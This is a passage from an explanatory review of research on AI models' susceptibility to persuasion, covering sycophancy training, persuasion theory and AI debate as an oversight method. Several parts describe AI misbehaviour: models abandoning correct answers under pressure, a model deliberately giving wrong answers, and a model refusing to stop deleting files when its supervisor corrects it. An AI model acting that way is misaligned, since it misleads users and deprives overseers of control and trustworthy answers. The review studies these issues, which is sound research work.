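### Order effects in teams of models

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. Untrained teams scored 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first than when the weaker one did.

This happens because the model that starts is also the first to be influenced. Under the rules of the discussion, both models give their first answers independently, and then the starting model speaks again, having seen its partner's answer. It improves if its partner is stronger and gets worse if its partner is weaker.

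To measure this, the researchers divided the gap between the two orders by the difference in accuracy between the two models working alone. A ratio of 100% would mean the wrong order erased the stronger model's whole advantage. The ratio was 82.1% for two untrained models, 50.8% when the stronger one had accept-only training, and 17.8% when it had balanced training. Average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. Llama-3.1-70B alone was right on about 73% of trivia questions in the "Are you sure?" test, so the improved team did about as well as its better member.

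Balanced training also helped teams answer yes-or-no questions that require commonsense reasoning. Untrained teams were 78.5% accurate when the weaker model went first and 73.2% accurate when the stronger one did. After balanced training, they were 77.7% and 78.5% accurate, respectively. The training raised accuracy in the worse order but not in the better one, so a developer who knew which model was stronger could have got the same result by always letting it go second.

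That advice would backfire under other rules. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied teams of two weak models and one strong one, using ten combinations of models, including some from the Gemini 3 generation. Only the first speaker answered independently, while the others read the earlier messages first. When the strong model spoke last, it had less influence and the team was less accurate. Similarly, when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues were building their trees, the second model copied the first unless both answered alone.

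Xu and colleagues instructed the strong model to be less agreeable in order to restore its influence. This shifted influence toward it and improved accuracy more than the other personality instructions they tried. But a disagreeable model helps only if it is usually right, so this approach requires knowing which model is stronger. Balanced training is more useful when nobody knows this, or when different models are stronger on different subjects.

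The order of arguments can also sway a model that only judges a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) presented the same debates to model judges in both orders. Under one set of instructions, a Gemma model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 94.8% when it read the correct side's argument first, and fell to 29.3% when it read that argument second. Averaging the results over both orders would hide most of this effect.

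Even a well-run discussion may add little to independent answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with a majority vote that used the same amount of computing. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, but with Llama-3.1-8B the difference was too small to be sure of. Compared with letting each model reconsider alone, debate also raised the rate at which all the models agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Ministral model abandoned its correct answers to hard arithmetic problems 70% of the time after reading its peers' reasoning.

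### What the trained model relies on

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues wanted to know how a model with balanced training decides whether to flip. They took discussions in which Llama-3.1-8B either kept its answer or adopted its partner's, and used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to predict which it would do. They gave the regression six pieces of information:

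- how much the untrained model's answers varied when it answered the question 20 times;
- the probability that the trained model gave its own answer;
- the probability that it gave the partner's answer;
- how confident its own previous message sounded;
- how confident the partner's message sounded;
- whether the partner was right.

The regression predicted 96.4% of the decisions correctly. With only the two probabilities, it predicted 95.9% correctly, and none of the other four variables had a statistically significant effect. The model seems to pick whichever of the two answers it rates as more plausible. This can work even when it couldn't have produced the right answer itself, much as a quiz player may recognize a name they couldn't recall.

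However, the paper's table of regression weights contradicts this account. If the regression predicts flips, a more plausible original answer should make a flip less likely, and a more plausible alternative should make it more likely. The table shows the opposite signs, +0.36 for the original answer and −0.36 for the alternative. Most likely, the regression predicted keeping the answer and the caption describes it wrongly. The weight for varied answers, −0.64, wasn't significant, but it also fits this explanation, because a model with unstable answers should be less likely to keep one.

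The 96% is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers measured the model's probabilities before or after it read its partner's argument. If they measured them afterward, the result is nearly true by definition, since a model's probability of giving an answer predicts whether it gives that answer. If they measured them from the question alone, the result means that the argument hardly mattered.

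Suppose the model does go by its own sense of plausibility. The invented probabilities below show what would then happen on the nitrogen question.

| The model's knowledge | Own answer | Partner's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Nitrogen, 70% | Carbon, 5% | Keeps the right answer |
| Would recognize the answer | Carbon, 20% | Nitrogen, 40% | Corrects its mistake |
| Is confidently wrong | Carbon, 70% | Nitrogen, 5% | Keeps the wrong answer |
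| Is right by luck | Nitrogen, 10% | Carbon, 20% | Gives up the right answer |

The confidently wrong model starts with odds of 14 to 1 in favor of carbon. If its partner quotes a chemistry textbook in support of nitrogen, and such quotations accompany right answers 20 times as often as wrong ones, the odds become 20 to 14 for nitrogen, and the model should switch. A model that only compares its own probabilities will keep answering carbon. It would make the same mistake on any question whose answer had changed since its training, because the old answer would still look more plausible.

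A confidently wrong model may also mislead its partner. The researchers read 20 team discussions, and in 11 of them the model with balanced training repeated itself to persuade its partner. Both models also used phrases such as "I am 100% confident". These tactics helped the stronger model bring the weaker one to the right answer, but they would presumably work for a wrong answer too.

### Holistic DPO

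Tan and colleagues built a similar method, Holistic DPO, on their DuET-PD test. They used GPT-4o mini to write the replies that Llama-3.1-8B should have given in dialogues where a simulated user argued with it, instead of letting two models talk and scoring the results. GPT-4o mini had the right answer, so it wrote a polite refutation when the user was wrong and a thank-you with an explanation when the user was right.

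Each turn of argument yielded two preference pairs. One favored the ideal reply over the model's original reply, and the other favored the correct answer when the researchers asked the question again. Three turns gave six pairs for each combination of question and argument style. The full set had 24,486 pairs for resisting misinformation, 22,722 for accepting corrections, and 1,124 examples that rewarded correct initial answers. The resist-only version left out the pairs for accepting corrections.

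The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B responded after three turns of argument. It includes versions that used only a fifth of the training questions.

| Method | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Safe answers given up | Unsafe answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Instruction only | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only, all questions | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
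| Resist-only, a fifth | 72.1% | 92.3% | 13.6% | 64.8% |
| Holistic, all questions | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| Holistic, a fifth | 84.3% | 96.5% | 24.6% | 86.4% |

Full resist-only training produced a model that almost nobody could persuade to change its answer. Holistic DPO did much better on safety questions, where d′ rose from about −1.0 to 1.6. On knowledge questions, the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers, and d′ rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6.

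An imbalance in the data may explain the difference. Questions that Llama-3.1-8B had first answered correctly produced resisting pairs, and those it had answered incorrectly produced accepting pairs. The model had done far better on safety than on knowledge. Judging by the proportions in the test, roughly three in five resisting pairs were about safety and roughly three in four accepting pairs were about knowledge. The two kinds of pairs were therefore unbalanced within each subject, though balanced overall. A model could reduce its loss partly by resisting on safety questions and accepting on the rest, which is roughly what this one learned to do.

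The results of training on a fifth of the questions also weaken the case for balance. Resist-only training on that fifth gave nearly the same results as Holistic DPO on all the questions, and slightly better ones on knowledge, with about a ninth of the training examples. Further resist-only training destroyed the model's ability to accept corrections. For this model, stopping early achieved much of what balanced pairs did, although a developer would need a test with both kinds of persuasion to know when to stop. More data didn't improve discernment under Holistic DPO either. Training on all the questions instead of a fifth made the model resist both right and wrong suggestions more often, and d′ fell slightly in both subjects.

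Tan and colleagues emphasize that training raised the model's accuracy on safety questions after misleading arguments from 4.2% to 76.5%. Part of this gain came from better initial answers, since the trained model chose the safe option 89% of the time before any argument, up from 72%. They also trained only Llama-3.1-8B, which had been among the easiest models to persuade and so had more room to improve than most.

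### Plain instructions

A developer can also just tell a model how to behave. Tan and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B to weigh evidence carefully, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be incorrect. As the table shows, this barely changed its behavior on knowledge questions. On safety questions, the instruction improved both rates, and the model corrected more unsafe answers than it did after full Holistic DPO. But the model still abandoned four out of five of its safe answers, so the instruction alone would protect it poorly.

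Instructions have a different weakness with current models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. Each question came with a suggested answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Half of the suggestions were right answers to questions the model had got wrong.

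The researchers then added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models adopted fewer suggestions from the user, but also fewer from the trustworthy sources, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. Telling a model not to defer to users therefore seems to make it more reluctant to change its answer for anyone.

The models also differed in this way without added instructions. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. But when a trustworthy source suggested the right answer, Opus 5 accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A developer who chose between them on sycophancy alone would pick Opus 5, which is much harder to correct.

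### Later training methods

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating persuasion-balanced training. They used direct preference optimization on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. One version of the training taught the models to keep right answers when a user objected without giving reasons. Another taught them to correct wrong answers when they received a reference note with the evidence, and a joint version taught both.

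Training only one behavior often harmed the other, as in the earlier studies. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained only to resist, it gave in to unsupported objections 33 points less often on a fact-checking test, but its use of good evidence fell by about 50 points. Joint training reduced this harm. On the same test, the jointly trained model gave in 26 points less often and used evidence slightly more. Across the four models and four sets of questions, however, joint training improved both behaviors in only nine of 16 cases.

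Joint training had the worst results on Qwen3-8B, making it give in more often on three of the four sets of questions, by 7 to 18 points. Before training, this model gave up only 17% of its right answers under pressure, compared with 50% to 74% for the other three models. Training that helps a very suggestible model may therefore harm one that already resists well.

These results are weaker than those of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, even though the task was easier in one respect. Good advice always came with evidence and bad advice never did, so a model could have scored well by accepting every reference note. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether their trained models would also accept a false note.

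Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of ideal replies. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO in simulated quiz contests. The model saw other players' answers and received a reward for a correct final answer, so it had to learn for itself when to follow the others.

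This produced the best overall accuracy of the methods compared, including instructions and ordinary training on correct responses. But the models became less robust than untrained ones, meaning that their accuracy changed by a larger proportion when other players' answers were present. For example, a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 48% when those answers are present has lost 4% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 70% to 63% has lost 10%. The second model is less robust but still right more often. A developer who cares about the final answer may therefore find a loss of robustness acceptable.

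In these contests, Song and colleagues defined a trusted player as one who had often agreed with the model in earlier rounds, whether or not the model had been right. This makes the contests a harsh test of judgment, because a player who shared the model's mistakes could look more trustworthy than one who had corrected them.

Another reinforcement learning method, from *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), changes the reward by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that favors answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions and with enough responses, repeating the user's view receives a lower average reward than answering honestly. It doesn't prove that training with this reward makes a model less sycophantic.

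Two later groups confirmed that training a model only to resist can make it reject corrections, and Ma and colleagues found this on newer models from other families. Balanced training has a more mixed record. It clearly helped the Llama models but was much less successful on Qwen3-8B. Stengel-Eskin, Tan, Ma, Song and their colleagues all trained models from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show what balanced training would do to a model like Opus 5. They also used models or fixed scripts to supply the arguments. Unlike a script, a person might notice which arguments didn't persuade the model and try something else.

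One reason for the mixed record may be that models use some of the same parameters to give in to users and to accept good evidence. Shapira and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the 1,000 parameters in each that most supported giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models gave in less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from trustworthy sources, while their results on unrelated tasks barely changed. When the researchers searched instead for parameters that supported accepting trustworthy sources, about a third were also in the first set. By comparison, repeating the original search with new examples recovered 70% to 85% of that set, so the overlap between the two behaviors is substantial but far from complete.

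Ma and colleagues tried to use that gap by adjusting models' internal activity as the models answered, after removing the part of the adjustment that the two behaviors shared. This modestly improved results on one set of questions, and only for some models.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) takes a related approach and steers the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the reply. Its test gives the model a question it can already answer, a user who asserts a second answer and a passage that supports a third. The reply shows whether the model kept its own answer or adopted the user's or the passage's. But the passages are deliberately false, so the model passes the test by replacing its correct answer with the incorrect one the passage supports.

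## What limits a listener who wants only beneficial persuasion

Training and good habits can make a listener better at telling right advice from wrong, but only if the two differ in some way the listener can detect.

### When right and wrong messages look the same

Suppose a listener receives 100 messages that each disagree with the listener's answer. In 70 cases the message is right and the listener is wrong, and in the other 30 it is the other way around. The messages give the same kinds of reasons in the same tone, and the listener has no other evidence.

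| What the listener accepts | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | 70 | 30 |
| Half of them, at random | 35 | 15 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Those that pass an outside check | 63 | 6 |

Discernment is zero in the first three rows. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then under the switching rule the listener should accept every message, which brings 70 corrections and 30 errors, for a net gain of 40. Rejecting every message would avoid the errors but lose the corrections. More training wouldn't help, because training can only teach a model to use differences that exist.

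The last row assumes a check that passes 90% of right messages and 20% of wrong ones. The check raises the net gain from 40 to 57, so it is worthwhile if 17 more right answers justify running 100 checks.

The argument is valid, but real messages are seldom identical. A false proof of a theorem must contain a mistake, which a careful reader can find. But anyone can write "I'm a doctor", and a persuader who knows what listeners trust can imitate it. If listeners favor messages that cite a source, misleading persuaders will cite sources too, and citations will become weaker evidence. The argument therefore applies best to features that are easy to imitate, such as fluency, confidence and politeness. To do better, a listener needs evidence from outside the message, or something in it that a misleading persuader would struggle to fake.

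### What a persuader has reason to say

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking what a self-interested persuader would say to a listener who knows the persuader is self-interested. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and messages are more informative when the two parties want more similar things.

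For example, suppose the right amount for a client to invest is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the adviser knows it. The client wants to invest exactly that amount, but the adviser earns a commission and wants the client to invest $10 more. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would overstate the right amount by $10, so the client can't take them at face value.

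A vaguer message can still inform the client. Suppose the adviser says only "low", meaning less than $30, or "high", meaning more. The client then invests the middle of the range, which is $15 for "low" and $65 for "high". If the right amount is $30, the adviser wants the client to invest $40, which is equally far from both. The adviser therefore prefers the result of saying "low" when the right amount is below $30 and "high" when it is above, and so has no reason to lie. But if the adviser wanted the client to invest at least $25 too much, even this two-word code would fail and the client would learn nothing.

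A persuader can also sway a listener without lying. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 of the 100 cases. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, and in the model the judge convicts when the odds are even. She convicts 60 people, twice as many as are guilty, and is still right only 70 times, because the evidence corrects her verdict in 30 cases and makes it wrong in 30 others.

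The judge is no worse off than before because she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If she mistook it for a neutral one, she could end up worse off. For example, if an investigation incriminated everyone and she believed it incriminated only the guilty, she would convict all 100 defendants and be right 30 times. People who talk to a chatbot are often in a similar position, because they see the facts it presents but not how it selected them. GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories even when its instructions allowed only accurate arguments.

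### Where a listener's other evidence runs out

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still watch where others are going, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. A listener can likewise be both trusting and vigilant, because vigilance rules out only blind trust.

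Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty a greater danger than incompetence, because other people are wrong no more often than we are but may gain by deceiving us. This reasoning applies less well to AI models. The model that invented answers about film details had nothing to gain from misleading anyone, and a model can be far more reliable than its listener on one subject and far less reliable on another. A listener therefore has to watch for mistakes as well as deception.

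#### The listener's own knowledge

Listeners who judge advice by what they already know can reject a correction when they are confidently wrong. Their knowledge also helps them judge it best on the questions where they need advice least.

This limit may explain some apparently successful teamwork. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model beat both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people who finished with the right answer had sent the model about 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who finished with a wrong one. People who sent no messages did best. The researchers suspect that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

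Hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the message counts don't prove this explanation. But if it is right, the team's advantage came from what people already knew, and it will shrink as models answer more questions correctly. The strategy doesn't protect a person who has no idea of the answer when the model is wrong.

#### Checking the claim

Lying is riskier for a persuader when the listener can check claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates economic models in which people can say anything from models in which they can withhold information but can't lie. A listener who can look up every claim is closer to the second situation, and can also learn from what a persuader leaves out. If a persuader could easily have shown the relevant textbook page but didn't, the listener has some reason to think the page doesn't support the claim.

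A nonexpert may not know what to look up. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they rated how likely each option was to be right, saw GPT-4's answer, rated the options again, spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final rating. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

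Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although they moved toward it less in those cases. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias.

Finding no contradiction can be evidence that an answer is right, though. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. When someone finds none, the odds that GPT-4 is right rise from 3:1 to about 4:1. Because that happens with 70% of wrong answers, even a rational researcher would become more confident in most of them. A biased researcher would become more confident than the search justified. That seems likely for at least some participants, such as one who admitted to not understanding the question and leaning toward the AI because it is usually right.

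Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions would help a nonexpert find the right answer.

#### The persuader's record

Even young children pay attention to a speaker's record. In two experiments summarized on PhilArchive, most four-year-olds trusted an informant who had been accurate before, unless the informant contradicted what the children had seen themselves. Some monkeys also ignore alarm calls from an individual that has raised false alarms, according to Sperber and colleagues.

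A record of 70 right messages out of 100 justifies accepting the next one, but doesn't show whether that message is right. A record broken down by subject can help. If the persuader was right on 60 of 65 chemistry questions and 10 of 35 legal ones, a listener who accepted only the chemistry advice would correct 60 answers and change five right answers to wrong ones.

Past accuracy also predicts future accuracy only if the persuader stays the same. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. A dishonest persuader can answer 99 minor questions correctly and then mislead on an important one. Someone with a bad record can open a new account.

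#### The persuader's incentives

*Institutions of epistemic vigilance* notes that people are sensitive to whether a source has a reason to lie. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot whether to buy a longer warranty should remember that the shop profits from selling it. The chatbot would recommend the warranty whether or not it was worth buying, so the shop's profit is a reason to give the recommendation less weight but doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong. A person also can't easily find out what a model's training rewarded or what instructions its operator gave it.

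Aligning a sender's incentives more closely with the listener's can increase or reduce the information the sender reveals. The sender reveals more in Crawford and Sobel's model, where misreporting carries no penalty. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the sender can't misreport the evidence, closer alignment can lead the sender to reveal less.

### Setting two persuaders against each other

A listener who can't evaluate one persuader might do better by hearing two who disagree. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Debate helps if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one.

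Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. In most studies the experimenter assigns that answer, and it is wrong half the time. In "open consultancy" the model argues for its own answer, which makes this version much harder for debate to outperform.

The results most favorable to debate come from comparing it with assigned consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for an answer it was given. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about controversial factual claims with judges who held different views on COVID-19. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among skeptics. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges told to imitate people of particular backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time.

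*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used questions about obscure scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three short turns. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy in a separate group that heard a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

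The gain was probably smaller than it looks. The judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so some improvement was likely anyway. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people judged a debate and 80 heard a consultant, and with groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. However, about 127 other people read a debate before discussing it in groups, and they improved from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. Combining them with the debate group gives a rise from about 47% to 61%, which is better evidence that debate helped.

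Debate was less reliable when the judge was a model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with open consultancy, using AI judges, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model wrote an answer to a programming or visual logic problem and argued for it. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers.

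Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the two unsuccessful pairs, judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because they summarized what the critic said instead.

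Judges did just as well with the critic's first message alone as they did with further argument. That message might contain an input that made the program fail, which helps because the judge can test it. In these experiments, then, a good critic mostly made checking easier.

Earlier results were also mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate has beaten consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, but its advantage shrank when everyone had the same information. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that adding persuaders can leave a listener worse off when presenting evidence takes resources, because each persuader may reveal less when others reveal more.

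### Whether debate beats deferring to the model

A debate is useful in practice only if the judge ends up more accurate than someone who asks the model and accepts its answer. The experiment on obscure topics didn't test this directly, but it included models that answered the same kinds of questions before seeing a debate.

| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| People, before a debate | 41.3% |
| People, after a debate | 57.6% |
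| Groups of people, by a vote weighted by confidence after a debate | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, alone | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alone | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, alone | 92.9% |

A person who copied the answers of any one of these three models would have scored at least 19 points higher than the human judges, even though the researchers chose the models to be weaker than the debaters.

Deference works this well only if the model answers honestly. Suppose a model knows the answer to 90% of the questions but sometimes deliberately gives a wrong one. It would have to do so on more than about a third of questions before copying it became less accurate than judging a debate, which was 57.6% accurate. A listener may still prefer debate where one well-chosen lie could do great harm, but these human judges were wrong so often that debate would offer little protection.

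Other experiments have failed to show an advantage over deference. In the GPT-4 study, participants scored 73% or 74% after 20 minutes of research per question, while copying GPT-4 would have scored 75%. In a preliminary experiment with an older model and 192 people, the model alone scored 75%. People who talked to it scored 69%, and those who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The researchers knew of no public test in which a method of this kind had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

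In the programming and logic experiment, debate did beat open consultancy, though the judges were AI models. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own score, so someone who followed the critic without a judge would have done about as well. Asking a strong model to check an answer may be useful, but these results don't show that adding a weaker judge helps much.

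### Choosing what counts as beneficial

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect its title describes in debates on subjective and moral questions, which have no agreed answer. The debaters might have had better arguments for the side they favored, or just argued for it more effectively. Without an answer key, it is hard to say whether the judges who agreed with them were helped or misled.

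For many refusals, developers can also disagree about whether persuading the model to answer was beneficial. Suppose two developers review the same 100 conversations, in which a model refuses to discuss drug doses and then answers after the user explains why they are asking. One developer thinks the model should help unless it sees signs of danger, and counts 80 of the changes as beneficial. The other wants proof of a medical role, and counts 40. Each count is correct by that developer's standard, but models trained on the two sets of judgments would learn different behavior.

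One possible standard for beneficial persuasion is whether the listener still approves of their change of mind after hearing the other side and having time to think. This respects people's own values, but persuasion can alter the judgment they later use to review it. For example, someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may be glad to have heard about it.

Another standard depends only on the persuader's methods, whatever the final answer. Persuasion would count as beneficial if it used true and relevant reasons and no threats or flattery. People who disagree about the answer could agree on this. But the prosecutor in the earlier example reported every result honestly and still chose an investigation that served his own interests, so the rule would also have to cover what the persuader left out.

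A third option is to follow an authority, such as the law, a professional code or a developer's written policy. This gives researchers a definite standard to use when counting beneficial and harmful cases, but people can still disagree about who should have that authority. Preference training also requires choosing an authority, because someone has to decide which reply in each pair is better.

### Resistance to legitimate correction

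A model's developers and operators sometimes need to correct it. Developers can retrain it without persuading it of anything, but operators also correct it through messages while it is in use. For example, a hospital might tell its chatbot that the recommended dose of a drug has changed. A chatbot that had learned to resist persuasion might keep giving the old dose.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, among others, found that training or instructing models to resist persuasion can make them reject correct advice too. The advice in these experiments came from quiz partners, simulated users and reference sources. None of it came from someone with authority over the model, so the experiments don't directly show whether a firmer model would resist its own developer.

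Even perfect discernment wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a model is right in 90 of every 100 disagreements with its supervisor. Under the switching rule, it should usually keep its answer. But if they disagree about whether to delete a company's files, the supervisor needs to be able to stop the model without first persuading it, including in the ten cases where the model is wrong and sure that it is right.

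One solution is to separate what a model believes from what it does. A model could stop deleting files when its supervisor tells it to, while still believing the deletion was correct and saying so. Because the model is deferring, the supervisor's identity matters more than their reasons, and identity can be established by a login but not by a persuasive message.

The model can also treat a request to stop differently from a request to go ahead. Obeying a false order to stop usually causes a delay, while obeying a false order to delete the files could destroy them. It would therefore make sense to let almost anyone stop the model but very few people authorize something risky. This doesn't work where stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a system that monitors patients overnight. Someone could also steal a login, and an authorized person can give a harmful order.

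### The case for firmness, openness or checking

The case for firmer models is strongest when many of the people arguing with them mean harm. An attacker can keep trying, and a trick that works once may work on every copy of the model. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. Firmness also protects users who express doubt without knowing the answer, since some models abandon correct answers when just asked whether they are sure.

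The best argument against firmness is that a model that resists persuasion also keeps its wrong answers. Its knowledge becomes outdated, and honest users often know things it can't, such as what their own contract says or whether the program it wrote runs.

Models that were more open to persuasion would accept corrections from such users. If 70 of every 100 objections are right and the model can't tell which, accepting them all makes it more accurate. But that share may fall once people learn that the model accepts every objection. If 50 more misleading messages arrived for every original 100, the model would correct 70 answers and abandon 80 correct ones. Openness is safer where nobody gains by misleading the model and a mistake is easy to reverse, as when a student asks for another look at a homework problem.

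A good check lets a model accept more right advice and less wrong advice. Checking works well when it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the persuader, such as running a program, repeating a calculation or looking up an order number. But many claims can't be checked this way. The freelancers had 20 minutes and the internet, and still became more confident in wrong answers about law and surgery. A search also can't settle a question of values. Where a check isn't possible, the developer still has to decide how firm the model should be, and the better choice depends on how often objections are right and which mistake does more harm.
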